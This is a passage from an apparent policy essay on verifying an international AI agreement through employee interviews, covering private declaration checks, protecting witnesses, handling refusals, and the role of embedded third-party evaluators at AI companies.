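For more sensitive material, Baker and colleagues describe a way for an employee to check a declaration that the inspectors never see:

1. The host state loads the declaration onto a personal computer. It might contain training code, or a list of how many chips each project received.
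2. The verifier takes a digital fingerprint of the files, to confirm that they match what the host state has declared elsewhere.
3. The employee reads the parts about her own work. A representative of each side supervises her, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
4. She tells the verifier whether the declaration matches what she knows.

This method protects the company's secrets from the inspectors and makes it harder for the host state to intimidate the employee. She would need to answer in private, and both sides would have to be sure that the computer wasn't recording which pages she read. The method wouldn't work for model weights, which usually need a computing cluster.

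Scher and Thiergart also suggest using interviews to estimate what a secret project's models can do. Inspectors could ask which tasks a team now leaves to an unreleased model. A researcher could answer this without describing the model's design, and the inspectors could check whether other teams had also handed over those tasks.

### Following up without exposing the witness

The IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with other sources, such as news and scientific papers. Krawec credits this comparison for much of the agency's effectiveness and recommends the same approach for AI. An interview should prompt a check of other records, because many leads will be false. If 1% of interviewees who know nothing about a violation still say something that suggests one, inspectors should expect about 1.5 false leads and only 0.4 real ones over the four rounds in the earlier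 example, even though a violation is taking place.

Baker and colleagues set out increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier could first ask the host state to clarify, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. It could then concentrate on one organisation and interview more of its staff. If doubts remained, it could ask for more intrusive access, such as reading the code directly. In extreme cases, it could demand that the host state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. At the $2 per H100-hour that Baker and colleagues assume elsewhere, switching off 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day. One person's unsupported statement shouldn't be enough to trigger a shutdown.

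A request for clarification can also expose a witness if it concerns something only a few people knew, such as which cluster was busy on a particular night. The inspectors could instead ask for three months of logs from every cluster at several companies. They could also wait until the next routine round, unless the violation was urgent. Both precautions take time, and the first gives analysts much more to read.

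### When somebody refuses

Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could either define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation or presume that it indicates a substantive one. The first option is better for interviews because the verifier could apply the agreed penalty without claiming that the refusal proved there was a hidden project.

An individual's refusal should carry no penalty. The verifier could draw a replacement and count the refusals. If about 10% of people normally decline, it should expect about four refusals among 40 randomly selected people. If people decided independently, the chance of 12 or more refusals would be below 1 in 1,000. A dozen refusals could still have an innocent cause, such as a company lawyer advising everyone to stay away, so the verifier would next ask why people refused.

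### What embedded evaluators would add

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same month to match this commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). As of 7 October, neither company appears to have announced that its evaluators have started work.

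Inspectors who are in the building every day, like the auditors in Article IX, don't have to give advance notice. They learn who works with whom, may see when four specialists stop coming to meetings, and can ask about it the same afternoon, before anybody has prepared an answer. Wasil and colleagues discuss continuous monitoring of data centres and chip factories for similar reasons, and cite START I, a nuclear arms treaty that stationed inspectors permanently at certain facilities.

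The promised evaluators would be in a weaker position than treaty inspectors. The companies made the promise voluntarily, and no foreign government has a right to the results. Evaluators who spend months in an office may also come to like the people they are supposed to question, or hope to work for them. Even an excellent programme at two American companies would give the United States no information about a laboratory in China.

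The evaluators could still help test an interview protocol. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes, including voluntary ones at companies, and for exercises in which experts try to defeat the checks. A company could tell 50 volunteers about a harmless, invented project and ask them to hide it. The evaluators would then interview those 50, mixed with 50 colleagues who knew nothing. If the 5% guess is right, two or three of the volunteers would reveal the project, and ten exercises would produce about 25 disclosures. The exercises would also show how often the evaluators wrongly suspected the colleagues who knew nothing. But the disclosures would all be accidental slips by people with nothing to fear, so the exercises couldn't show how many people would report a real violation, or how many would stay silent because their government had threatened them.
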